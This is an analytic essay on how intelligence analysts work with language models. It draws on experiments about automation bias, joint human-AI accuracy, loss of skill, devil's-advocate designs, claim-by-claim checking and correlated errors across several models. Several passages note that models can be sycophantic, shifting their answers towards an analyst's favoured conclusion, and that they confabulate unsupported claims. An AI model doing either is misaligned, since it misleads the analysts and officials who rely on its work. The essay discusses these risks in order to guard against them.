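A model's draft can be harder to check than an alert, which contains one claim that an operator can often check against an instrument. The draft may contain 40 claims, a choice of which reports to mention and a judgment about the future, with nothing to mark the sentence that is wrong. It also includes reasons, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence even in wrong answers.

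Prose can be easier to check than a bare warning light because it can include sources and reasoning. When a paragraph cites a cable and draws an inference from it, an analyst can read the cable and question the inference. The closest experiments so far used simpler forms of output, so whether people do this still needs to be tested.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), Alexander Choi and colleagues studied policy experts who sorted documents by topic, with or without a language model's suggestions. The experts worked faster with the suggestions, but their labels also moved closer to the model's. Their task is closer to intelligence work than identifying aircraft is, because the experts knew the subject and no measurement could settle which label was right. The lack of a settled answer also means that the shift does not prove the experts made errors, since some of the model's suggestions may have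 been better than their own ideas.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured accuracy as well as influence. They paid 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements were true. Each person judged 30 statements and had a link to a search engine. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, which the researchers derived from OpenAI's GPT-4o and adjusted to be well calibrated. People were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had copied the AI.

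The totals are similar, but the results differ greatly between easy and hard cases. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so their own research added something. When it gave a fairly confident estimate, below 33 or above 69 per cent, people would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided.

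People therefore worked less when the AI was confident and still gave too little weight to its advice. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. An analyst could easily make the same mistake by glancing at two cables, forming a firm impression and overruling a model that had correctly summarised forty.

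Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of people's own information. In a second experiment, accuracy was 68.9 per cent without the AI's probability and 72.3 per cent with it. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9 per cent, when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was fairly high and people decided the rest. Hiding the AI's probability from people made almost no difference under that arrangement.

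People can add less to the accuracy of newer models. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. People would still handle some cases. The estimate is based on how people behaved with GPT-4o's probabilities, not on a new trial.

An agency would need more evidence before it could safely divide its work this way. The statements came from Wikipedia, so researchers could measure how often the AI was right at each level of confidence. Participants also learned the correct answer after every statement. An agency estimating a foreign government's intentions rarely has either advantage.

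### How accurate are the two together?

A simple formula gives the accuracy of an analyst who reviews a model's answers:

joint accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

Here p is the share of answers the model gets right, w is the share of its right answers that the analyst overrides, and c is the share of its errors that the analyst catches and corrects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the analyst overrides 5 per cent of its right answers and corrects 30 per cent of its errors. Of 1,000 answers, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The analyst makes 45 of the right answers wrong and corrects 30 of the wrong ones, which leaves 885 right, a joint accuracy of 88.5 per cent.

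If the analyst working alone would be right 80 per cent of the time, the agency has gained a good deal of accuracy by introducing the model. But the analyst missed 70 of the model's 100 errors and introduced more errors than they corrected, so the final answers are slightly less accurate than the model's own 90 per cent.

With the same habits, the analyst improves a weak model and harms a strong one:

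| Model right alone, out of 1,000 | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 of 200 | 40 | 820 |
| 900 | 30 of 100 | 45 | 885 |
| 990 | 3 of 10 | about 50 | about 943 |

The analyst breaks even when the number of right answers they spoil equals the number of wrong answers they correct. With these figures, that happens when the model is about 86 per cent accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy, the analyst would have to catch 45 per cent of the model's errors to break even.

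Counting answers treats every mistake as equally bad, which is wrong for intelligence. The review in the 90 per cent case corrects 30 errors but introduces 45 new ones, so it does more good than harm if the corrected errors would have done, on average, more than one and a half times as much damage as the new ones. An agency could reasonably accept several misfiled reports to avoid one false claim about a nuclear cargo. But it would have to direct the checking towards claims that could do serious damage, because an analyst who checks at random will spend most of the time on claims that hardly matter.

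### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A real analyst whose model was right 99 per cent of the time would learn to trust it more. The analyst would then override fewer than 5 per cent of its right answers, but would also miss a larger share of its errors.

This can happen even when the analyst isn't lazy. In the 90 per cent case, the analyst objects to 75 answers and is right about 30 of them, or 40 per cent. If the analyst reviews the 99 per cent model in the same way, they object to about 52 answers and are right about only 3, or roughly 6 per cent. A sensible analyst whose objections are usually wrong will object less often. Suppose they now override only one in a thousand right answers and catch one in ten errors. The final accuracy is still 99 per cent, the same as without a review, and nine in ten of the model's errors get through.

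Checking also becomes less rewarding as the model becomes more accurate. If each check takes five minutes and the analyst detects 30 per cent of the errors checked, finding one error takes about 2.8 hours when the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and about 28 hours when it is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Few managers would want an analyst to spend most of a week finding one mistake unless it was important.

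Experiments support this. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people were more accurate overall with a less precise AI because they put in more effort. Agarwal and colleagues did not see this result among their own participants, so a better model does not always make the final result worse.

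Usually an agency should still want the better model. Even if nobody catches any of its errors, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, against the 70 model errors that got past the analyst in the earlier example. What the agency loses is a working safeguard for unusual cases. A model may be very accurate on routine reports and then fail on a new kind of deception, after months in which reviewers had every reason to stop looking closely. (Whether warnings, drills or a different screen can keep reviewers alert is a question about working methods.)

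### What a human final call can promise

Having the right to reject a model's answer does not help anyone recognise that it is wrong. In some of the Patriot incidents, a person had authority over the final decision. Officials often reassure the public that people will make the decisions, as Ratcliffe did in his speech in June 2026. That authority is valuable because a person can refuse an order or weigh information the model was not given. ICD 505 also keeps staff accountable for the analysis they sign.

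After studying the Patriot and Aegis cases, along with accidents involving cars and airliners, Kahn and colleagues concluded that keeping a human "in the loop" cannot prevent every accident or error. How many errors it prevents depends on what the person can see, how much time they have and whether they have evidence that did not come from the machine. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship examined how the report had been made. Rereading it would not have exposed the error, because it gave a clear account of a nuclear cargo.

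An agency could make its promise of human review more informative by measuring how many of a model's errors its reviewers catch and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. Without these figures, "a human reviewed it" could mean that an analyst caught nearly every serious mistake or approved whatever appeared on the screen.

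## Does help from a model make the analysis better?

Catching a model's errors is worth the effort only if the model brings some benefit. Supporters say it can read what analysts have no time to read, speed up warnings, suggest explanations that a tired team would miss, and criticise a draft at any hour. Experiments provide much stronger evidence for the claim about reading than for the others.

### The case for help

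SCSP and its partner, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, say that a typical assessment rests on a few strong pieces of evidence. Analysts gather and weigh these largely by hand, so they can easily overlook a report that complicates or contradicts the main argument. A model can take in far more reports at once, so SCSP expects broader and deeper assessments that reach decision-makers sooner. It also worries about delay in adopting the technology, because in 2024 some managers were banning generative AI or severely limiting it while adversaries might be learning to use it well.

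In *Emergent Intelligence*, a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists describe three phases of AI use. AI first takes over repetitive tasks, and people check its output. It then helps officers develop hypotheses and plan scenarios. Eventually it monitors world events and helps design ways of influencing adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. The writers acknowledge that their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI, and they offer no measurements. A weakness of the plan is that officers would have to judge complex strategies after AI had taken over much of the routine work through which earlier officers learned judgment. Analysts who had helped design an influence operation would also have a stake in reporting that it was working.

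RAND, a US research organisation, gives more cautious support. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) studied how the US Air Force could combine different kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. They see a role for AI, including older systems that follow rules written by experts, but only with carefully built datasets. They advise the Air Force to choose tools that fit existing work, because staff are tired of learning new ones, and to plan how to keep analysts from losing their skills. A target's location is also easier to check than a leader's intentions, because the target either is or isn't where the system placed it.

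### Thirty minutes on a gas attack

The most direct experiment on intelligence work comes from Germany. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, recruited 30 soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence. Each had half an hour to brief a commander on the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition stronghold in Syria, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force. Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas.

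Everyone worked from the same 50 news articles, all containing the words "Syria" and "poison gas". About a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third had nothing to do with it. Fourteen people used deepCOM, a tool whose language model answered questions, cited its sources and shortened the articles. Other software in the tool highlighted names, places and dates. Another 15 people had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search and no AI. The researchers excluded one person for technical reasons. Seven experienced military analysts then did the task without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average, and the researchers used their answers as the marking scheme.

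People with the tool scored 18.2 points on the written questions, compared with 11.5 for those without it. The gap is slightly more than one standard deviation, which is a large effect. But with so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

In the final five minutes, participants used NATO's five-step scale to rate how likely various statements were. Ratings by participants with the tool differed from the experts' by an average of 0.85, compared with 1.04 for participants without it. This 18 per cent improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Having the tool did not make people more confident. This surprised the researchers, but it is somewhat reassuring, because Heuer's racing handicappers grew more confident with extra information without becoming more accurate.

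The tool helped most with questions that had a short factual answer, such as a name or a number. On questions that required an argument, the two groups did not clearly differ. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. That is plausible, but an experiment with 29 people could easily miss a moderate benefit on the harder questions. Some of those questions also came late in the test, when both groups were running out of time.

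Two of the items were trick questions whose right answer was "none". One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The tool's search always found a passage that could pass for an answer, and the tool got both questions wrong. Analysts testing a rival hypothesis often ask this kind of question, and "none" may be the most useful answer they get. Participants with the tool scored below the others on only one of the 21 items, so they did at least as well as the others on at least one of the trick questions, despite the tool's wrong answer.

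The scores measure agreement with seven experts rather than accuracy. If someone with the tool had reached a better conclusion than the experts, the scores could not have shown it. The study also offers only weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that AI may save time. They compare the participants' 30 minutes with the experts' four hours, but they set the 30-minute limit, and the group without AI had the same limit.

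One of the four researchers, Sascha Krstanovic, works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper declares no commercial conflict of interest. This does not make the result wrong, but it is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment. They should also test ordinary chatbots. DeepCOM mostly shortens articles by cutting parts of sentences, because an earlier approach that let the model use its own words added facts from its training.

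A larger trial shows how an assistant can mislead people when their sources conflict. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. On tasks such as inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with the model worked faster and produced better results. In another task, a spreadsheet pointed to one conclusion and a detail in the interview notes pointed to another. Consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. A current model might well notice that detail, but an agency can't be sure in advance which conflicts its model will miss.

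### Forecasting with an assistant

In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult a GPT-4 assistant instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. Others could consult one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

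Surprisingly, the deliberately bad adviser also helped. People may have benefited from talking a question through, or its slanted answers may still have contained useful facts. The experiment cannot show why the adviser helped, and with only six questions, one unusual result can change the comparison between the two assistants.

An earlier, much larger competition funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, involved 1,085 people and 398 questions over eight months. Skilled forecasters who could see predictions from a set of statistical models did better than those who saw only historical data.

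These results come from a time when the best people still forecast better than language models. The best automated systems now roughly match professional forecasters on public questions, so if an analyst does better with such a system than without it, the improvement may come entirely from copying it. It is more useful to compare the assisted analyst with the system alone. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, estimated that people would add almost nothing to a leading 2026 model when judging whether statements were true. Analysts may add more when they have secret reports or know a foreign leader well, but those trials did not test this.

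### Advice below the pass mark

Models look much worse in tests of advice than in tests of forecasting. For *AI on the Frontline* (2025), the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace negotiations, put three requests for help to the free versions of six chatbots. The requests drew on its work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Reviewers graded the 18 replies without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The average score was 27 out of 100, and the pass mark was 50.

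IFIT repeated the test a year later. Its *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the average score rose to 37.1, but no chatbot passed. ChatGPT did best with 47.0, and Gemini's score fell from 37.8 to 30.6.

"Failing" here means scoring below 50. Reviewers judged each reply on ten criteria for good practice, giving 10 points for a strong yes, 5 for a yes, 0 for a no and −5 for a strong no. *From Prompt to Peace* (IFIT, 2025) explains that a reply with a plain yes on all ten criteria scores 50. IFIT therefore based the mark on its own scale, not on the scores of human mediators. A reply with five strong yeses and five noes would also reach 50, despite neglecting half of what the institute considers basic practice. ChatGPT's 2026 average was 3 points short of the mark, less than the 5 points gained by turning one no into a yes.

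In 2025 the chatbots scored lowest on finding out what the user wanted to achieve (an average of 0.1 out of 10) and on asking about the situation (0.2). They scored highest on putting local people first (5.7). One chatbot advised its user to contact leaders of other communities in Aleppo without asking whether this would be safe.

In IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025), a paragraph of instructions raised ChatGPT's score from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek's from 20.7 to 50.3 on two of the three scenarios. The institute had based the paragraph on its own marking criteria, so it in effect told the chatbots how they would be marked. But an agency can give its models marking criteria too, and the large gain suggests that much of the failure came from the chatbots' default behaviour.

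Advising a peace activist is different from estimating what a government will do, but analysts also have to find out what an official needs to decide before they answer the official's question. A chatbot that starts drafting immediately does so without asking about that decision.

### Who decides what the question is?

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, is more concerned about how a model affects the choice of question, which the experiments fixed in advance. In June 2026 she argued that older technologies gave analysts more data or processed it faster but left the reasoning to them. A language model proposes hypotheses and arranges arguments, which in her view makes it a "co-author" of the analysis. Colleagues also influence how an analyst sees a problem, but a model can do so at every step and for everyone in the organization.

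Pfaff warns that analysts may accept confident explanations that are wrong, that junior staff may have fewer of the conversations with mentors that teach them to think through a problem, and that models may draw everyone towards the most common interpretation. She presents no measurements of analysts to support these predictions. She also maintains that AI cannot think, and adds that models, when asked, describe themselves as unable to generate new knowledge. Those descriptions are weak evidence, since models learn them in training. But her main argument doesn't depend on whether AI can think, because a tool can affect what analysts look for without thinking.

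Martin describes intelligence as something that decision-makers delegate. An analyst who passes the reading to a model delegates it a second time, and the decision-maker depends on the analyst to judge whether that was wise. An expert on a country's army can judge this by noticing that a summary sounds wrong, but someone who has only ever read summaries of that army may not notice. The arrangement therefore works only as long as using models does not erode the expertise needed to supervise them.

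### What happens to skill

Doctors provide some of the clearest evidence of lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the fall. The AI was an image recognition system rather than a language model, but noticing a faint sign in a stream of mostly normal images is fairly similar to an analyst noticing one odd cable among hundreds.

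Beginners may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, 52 programmers learned to use unfamiliar software. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do much better than people who let it write the code. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar among nearly a thousand Turkish school students practising mathematics. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot later did 17 per cent worse in an exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

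A study of call centres suggests that people can also learn from a model. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer service workers, some of whom received replies suggested by a model. Productivity among those who received suggestions rose by about 15 per cent on average, and beginners gained the most. When the system broke down, workers who had used it still did better than they had before they started using it.

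The call centre's system was trained on conversations and on whether each one quickly solved the customer's problem. A model for intelligence analysts would have few such results to learn from, because it may take years to find out whether an estimate was right. A new analyst could more easily learn from it how to write an assessment well than how to reach a correct one. Pfaff's worry about mentoring therefore seems justified where a model does a junior analyst's reading and drafting, but less so where it explains a weapon system or prompts the analyst to defend a conclusion.

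### Better ideas, but fewer different ones

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that people who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch compared sets of ideas from earlier brainstorming experiments, and in 37 of 45 comparisons the ideas of people who had used ChatGPT were less varied. In one task, which was to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan, nine participants independently chose the same name for their toy.

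Suppose five analysts are trying to explain a military build-up, and each has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of the true explanation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Now suppose that all five instead rely only on the same list from a model, which includes the true explanation half the time. Each analyst's chance rises from 30 per cent to 50, but the team's falls from 83 per cent to 50. If the analysts had added the model's list to their own ideas, the team's chance would have been about 92 per cent.

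A model can broaden what each person considers while making the group more uniform. In another trial led by Dell'Acqua, with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, technical staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both produced a more balanced mix. This might help a lone analyst with a military background a good deal, but an agency that puts a soldier, an economist and a linguist on one team because they think differently could lose some of that difference.

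None of this shows that models draw analysts towards wrong interpretations. There are usually good reasons for the most common interpretation, and most American agencies reached the same wrong conclusion about Iraq's aluminium tubes without using a model. But the Energy Department's specialists disagreed because they knew about centrifuges. If everyone had first read the same model's explanation of the tubes, that disagreement might have been weaker or come later.

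### Where help is likely to pay

The evidence most clearly favours using a model to find facts in a fixed set of documents when time is short. There is also fairly good evidence that models help ordinary forecasters with public questions. The results are much less encouraging when sources contradict each other or the answer requires an argument. This is a poor sign for the CIA's plan to have AI help draft key judgments, because a key judgment is usually an argument about contradictory sources.

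Most of the other claimed benefits remain untested in intelligence work. The German participants were students, and experienced analysts might gain more from the tool because they know what to ask, or less because they already know where to look. A half-hour session also cannot show how two years of using the tool would affect an analyst's skill. No agency has published a trial showing that a model led its analysts to an explanation they would otherwise have missed, or that criticism from a model improved their assessments.

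Faster warning would be especially hard to demonstrate. A model that warned of an attack at every military exercise would eventually be right days before anyone else, and it would score well in a trial that counted only the attacks. A fair trial would also have to count the false alarms and check whether officials still took the model's warnings seriously when a real attack was coming.

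## Which working methods reduce these errors?

Analysts can catch more of a model's errors, or limit the damage, by changing how they work with it. Researchers have tested several such methods, mostly on members of the public doing simple tasks. One method that intelligence agencies particularly promote in training, the analysis of competing hypotheses, has done poorly in trials with intelligence analysts.

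### Judge first, then look

Analysts can resist automation bias more easily if they already have a view of their own. Before opening the model's draft, the analyst reads the main reports, then writes down a probability, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it. This note should stay out of the prompt, because a sycophantic model would adjust its answer to agree with the analyst.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this step along with other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Together, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and analysts who dislike this step may soon start typing "50 per cent" without thinking.

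The method adds reading time, and it helps little with a summary of 400 cables that only the model has read. Writing down a view can also make people less willing to change it, and the participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study already gave too much weight to their own information. An agency could check for this by keeping the notes and comparing them with the model's draft, the final version and the eventual outcome.

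### Ask for the opposite case too

Neutral prompts are meant to reduce sycophancy and framing effects. To write one, the analyst removes any preferred conclusion, loaded adjective or built-in premise from the question, including any that came from an official's tasking. Pulipaka and colleagues found that instructing the model to put accuracy first also helps.

Analysts can also ask the model for the case against a hypothesis. This takes seconds of computing and doubles the reading. It removes much of the slant, but it does not tell the analyst which case is right. In the earlier invented example, troops were gathering for an exercise, and a model that picked reports to fit an invasion returned seven alarming ones and three reassuring ones. If the analyst also asks for reports that fit an exercise, the model returns four alarming and six reassuring. Pooling all 20 gives odds of invasion of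 1.75¹¹ × 0.5⁹, or about 0.92 to 1. That is a probability of 48 per cent, almost the same as before the analyst read any reports. Ten reports chosen without regard to either hypothesis would have lowered it to 13 per cent.

It is therefore better to ask for a fair sample, such as every report on the border since 1 March or a random 20 of them. Random examples also worked best in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle.

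### A model that argues back

A devil's advocate targets over-reliance and the habit of settling on a first hypothesis. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested one with 140 people who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone picked a category, saw the AI's help and then picked again. The AI had one of three roles:

- The recommender named a category and highlighted words for and against it.
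- The analyser highlighted words for and against every category and recommended none, though it marked the two likeliest.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the person's choice, even when the AI had reached the same answer.

Some people worked with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, and others with one that was right 65 per cent of the time. People working alone were right about 80 per cent of the time.

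The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance, measured as the share of the AI's wrong answers on which people also ended up wrong. It also increased under-reliance, the share of the AI's right answers on which people ended up wrong. With the weaker AI, the analyser reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. People using the stronger AI did best with a plain recommendation. People were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was.

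Some of the extra under-reliance resulted from the design. When the AI agreed with someone, the devil's advocate was designed to hide this and present the case against their answer, so some people were bound to abandon right answers. Highlighted words are also a poor substitute for the arguments a current language model can write.

More argument does not always help, though. In a newer trial, *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with advice from a simple AI. Some also saw GPT-4's written analysis of each factor behind the advice. These analyses did not significantly improve their decisions, perhaps because the researchers had told GPT-4 to justify the advice whether or not it was right. People did better, and relied less on bad advice, when software showed them only a few of the analyses, chosen using data on how earlier participants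 had reacted. An agency could use this method only for questions with known answers, and it would be choosing which arguments its analysts see.

Betts warned that colleagues learn to ignore an official devil's advocate. A model that finds five serious flaws in every draft is no use, because its objections don't help analysts tell sound drafts from weak ones. Analysts could let the model answer "no serious objection" and test whether it objects more strongly to old assessments that turned out badly than to those that turned out well.

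### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured view. The analyst lists the hypotheses, then takes each report in turn and marks whether it fits or counts against each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks highest. The analyst then checks how the ranking would change if an important report were false.

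| Invented report | Attack | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops are gathering near the border | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The government calls it an exercise and keeps journalists away | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | Fits | Against | Against |
| The army has not called up its reserves | Against | Fits | Fits |
| **Reports against** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

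The first report is consistent with an attack, an exercise and a bluff, so it does not help the analyst choose between them, however alarming it looks. A bluff has the most evidence against it, because a government trying to frighten its neighbour would be unlikely to play down the threat. An attack and an exercise have equal evidence against them, so the analyst now knows to look for reports that would distinguish the two.

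A tie in the matrix can easily be mistaken for even odds. Suppose this army has gathered for exercises ten times as often as for attacks, and the reports about blood and reserves point in opposite directions with equal strength. The reports cancel out, so an exercise is still ten times as likely as an attack, but the matrix has no place for that history. It also treats each row as separate evidence, so it counts one agent's claim twice if two cables repeat it.

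*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps and were less likely than the others to take account of how common each possibility was. The evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) had already reported the same analysts' accuracy. The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent, meaning that they followed rules such as adding up to 100 per cent less closely. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

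Martha Whitesmith also found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people saw evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) tested ACH with evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence, and found that it gave people no advantage. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests that ACH may work better with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual layout.

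These experiments used small problems and mostly measured probabilities. They did not test whether a matrix helps a reviewer find the weak point in a long assessment, which may be its best use. In 1973, a reviewer with a matrix could have asked Israeli analysts why they had marked an unprecedented deployment as consistent with an exercise. But there is little evidence that adopting ACH would make an agency's probabilities more accurate.

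Training analysts to organise the numbers looks more promising. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts probability problems before and after brief instruction, and their answers became more coherent. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain.

### When a model fills in the matrix

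A matrix with eight hypotheses and 60 reports has 480 cells. An analyst who spent a minute on each cell would need eight hours. A model can fill in the matrix within minutes, attach the relevant passage to each cell, and repeat the process with the reports in another order. It can also replace "fits" and "against" with an estimate of how likely each report would be under each hypothesis. Software can then combine these estimates with the starting probabilities, which would repair the fault in the example above. The result would still depend on the model's guesses about those likelihoods.

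However, analysts fill in the matrix partly to make themselves think about each rival explanation, and they may skip that thinking if a model completes it for them. The ACH experiments tested people who did the work themselves, so they don't show whether a model would do it better or whether an analyst would learn anything from the result. If the model's input reveals which hypothesis the analyst favours, sycophancy may bias the ratings towards it across all 480 cells.

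A sensible compromise is for the analyst to list the hypotheses and fill in the ten most important rows before seeing the model's version. The analyst can then reread the reports behind the cells where the two versions differ.

### Check each claim against its source

Claim-by-claim checking is meant to catch confabulation and lost caveats. A reviewer splits the draft into separate factual claims, reads the passage cited for each one, and checks whether the passage supports the whole claim, including who said it and how sure they were. The reviewer removes any claim that has no cited passage.

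Review can help a good deal even if reviewers miss some errors. If they corrected four out of five errors in the earlier example of a 40-claim brief, the chance that the brief contained an error would fall from 33 per cent to about 8 per cent. Reviewers will not find a report that the draft should have cited but didn't, so someone also has to check a sample of the material the model left out.

The main drawback of checking a model's output by hand is the time it takes. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) warns that this checking could use up the time the model saved. At three minutes each, the 40 claims take two hours to check. Reviewers who don't have that long should start with the claims the key judgments depend on.

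Having a second model do the checking is cheaper but less reliable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise correct answers that it would have missed. A checking model is safer when it has to quote the supporting passage, because a person can then quickly confirm that the passage supports the claim.

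### Automated checks against ICD 203

The intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing have asked how to verify that a model's work meets ICD 203. Their research question, Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, covers objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. It points out that nobody would trust a human analyst who made up sources and answered the same question differently each time, but it reports no results.

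Software can already check some of the rules. A simple search can find a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence, or a probability word outside the official scale. Checking traceability is harder because a program has to compare each claim with its source. Reviewers can measure how often the program is right.

The text alone can't show whether an assessment is objective and politically independent, because one written to please a minister can still cite every source correctly and use "likely" exactly as the directive requires. Testing for this means changing the prompt, for example by reversing the policy that the user favours, and seeing whether the judgment changes. A passing result from a model can also mislead, because the model's verdict may depend on the checklist's wording, as Hwang and colleagues' experiments suggest. Managers may also read a badly reasoned draft less carefully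 once it has passed.

### Three models and a vote

Consulting several models targets errors and leanings that belong to only one of them. Suppose three models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and an analyst takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If three judgments each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate almost in half, to 10.4 per cent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 20 per cent.

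Current models fall between these extremes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The researchers calculate that the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than a single model. On a second set of questions, about safety, the vote did slightly worse than the models' average.

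As a rough illustration, suppose the three models in the calculation share all their errors 56 per cent of the time and err independently otherwise. That gives the same correlation of 0.56, and the majority is wrong 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 10.4, or about 15.8 per cent of the time. Voting then reduces errors by less than half as much as it would if the models always erred independently.

Larger panels have the same problem:

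- In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems. How often pairs of models failed together had predicted only 2.3 per cent. The higher figure rests on just 17 problems.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote by 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.
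- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

Spiro's figure needs careful interpretation because he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and nobody can fully predict outcomes. Two forecasters who always say 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The models were also old, and the figures for humans come from other research.

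Buying models from different companies does not prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but also that the more accurate any two models are, the more often they give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and found fewer shared failures between those whose raw text had fewer patterns in common. An agency could use this measure when choosing a second model. But a more varied panel is not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's errors became much more independent, yet its vote was still less accurate than that of the three leading models.

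Comparing drafts from several models is more useful for raising questions than for settling them, because disagreements between the drafts show the analyst which paragraphs to examine. Using three models, however, requires three security approvals and gives the analyst three drafts to read.

### Pfaff's five proposals

Pfaff, of the National Intelligence University, recommends changes for whole agencies:

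1. Mark which parts of an analysis came from AI, and describe the prompts.
2. Protect human methods of challenge, including dissent, devil's advocacy and structured analytic techniques.
3. Use several models together with human judgment, so that analysts do not all converge on one answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise confabulation, bias and overconfidence in a model's output.
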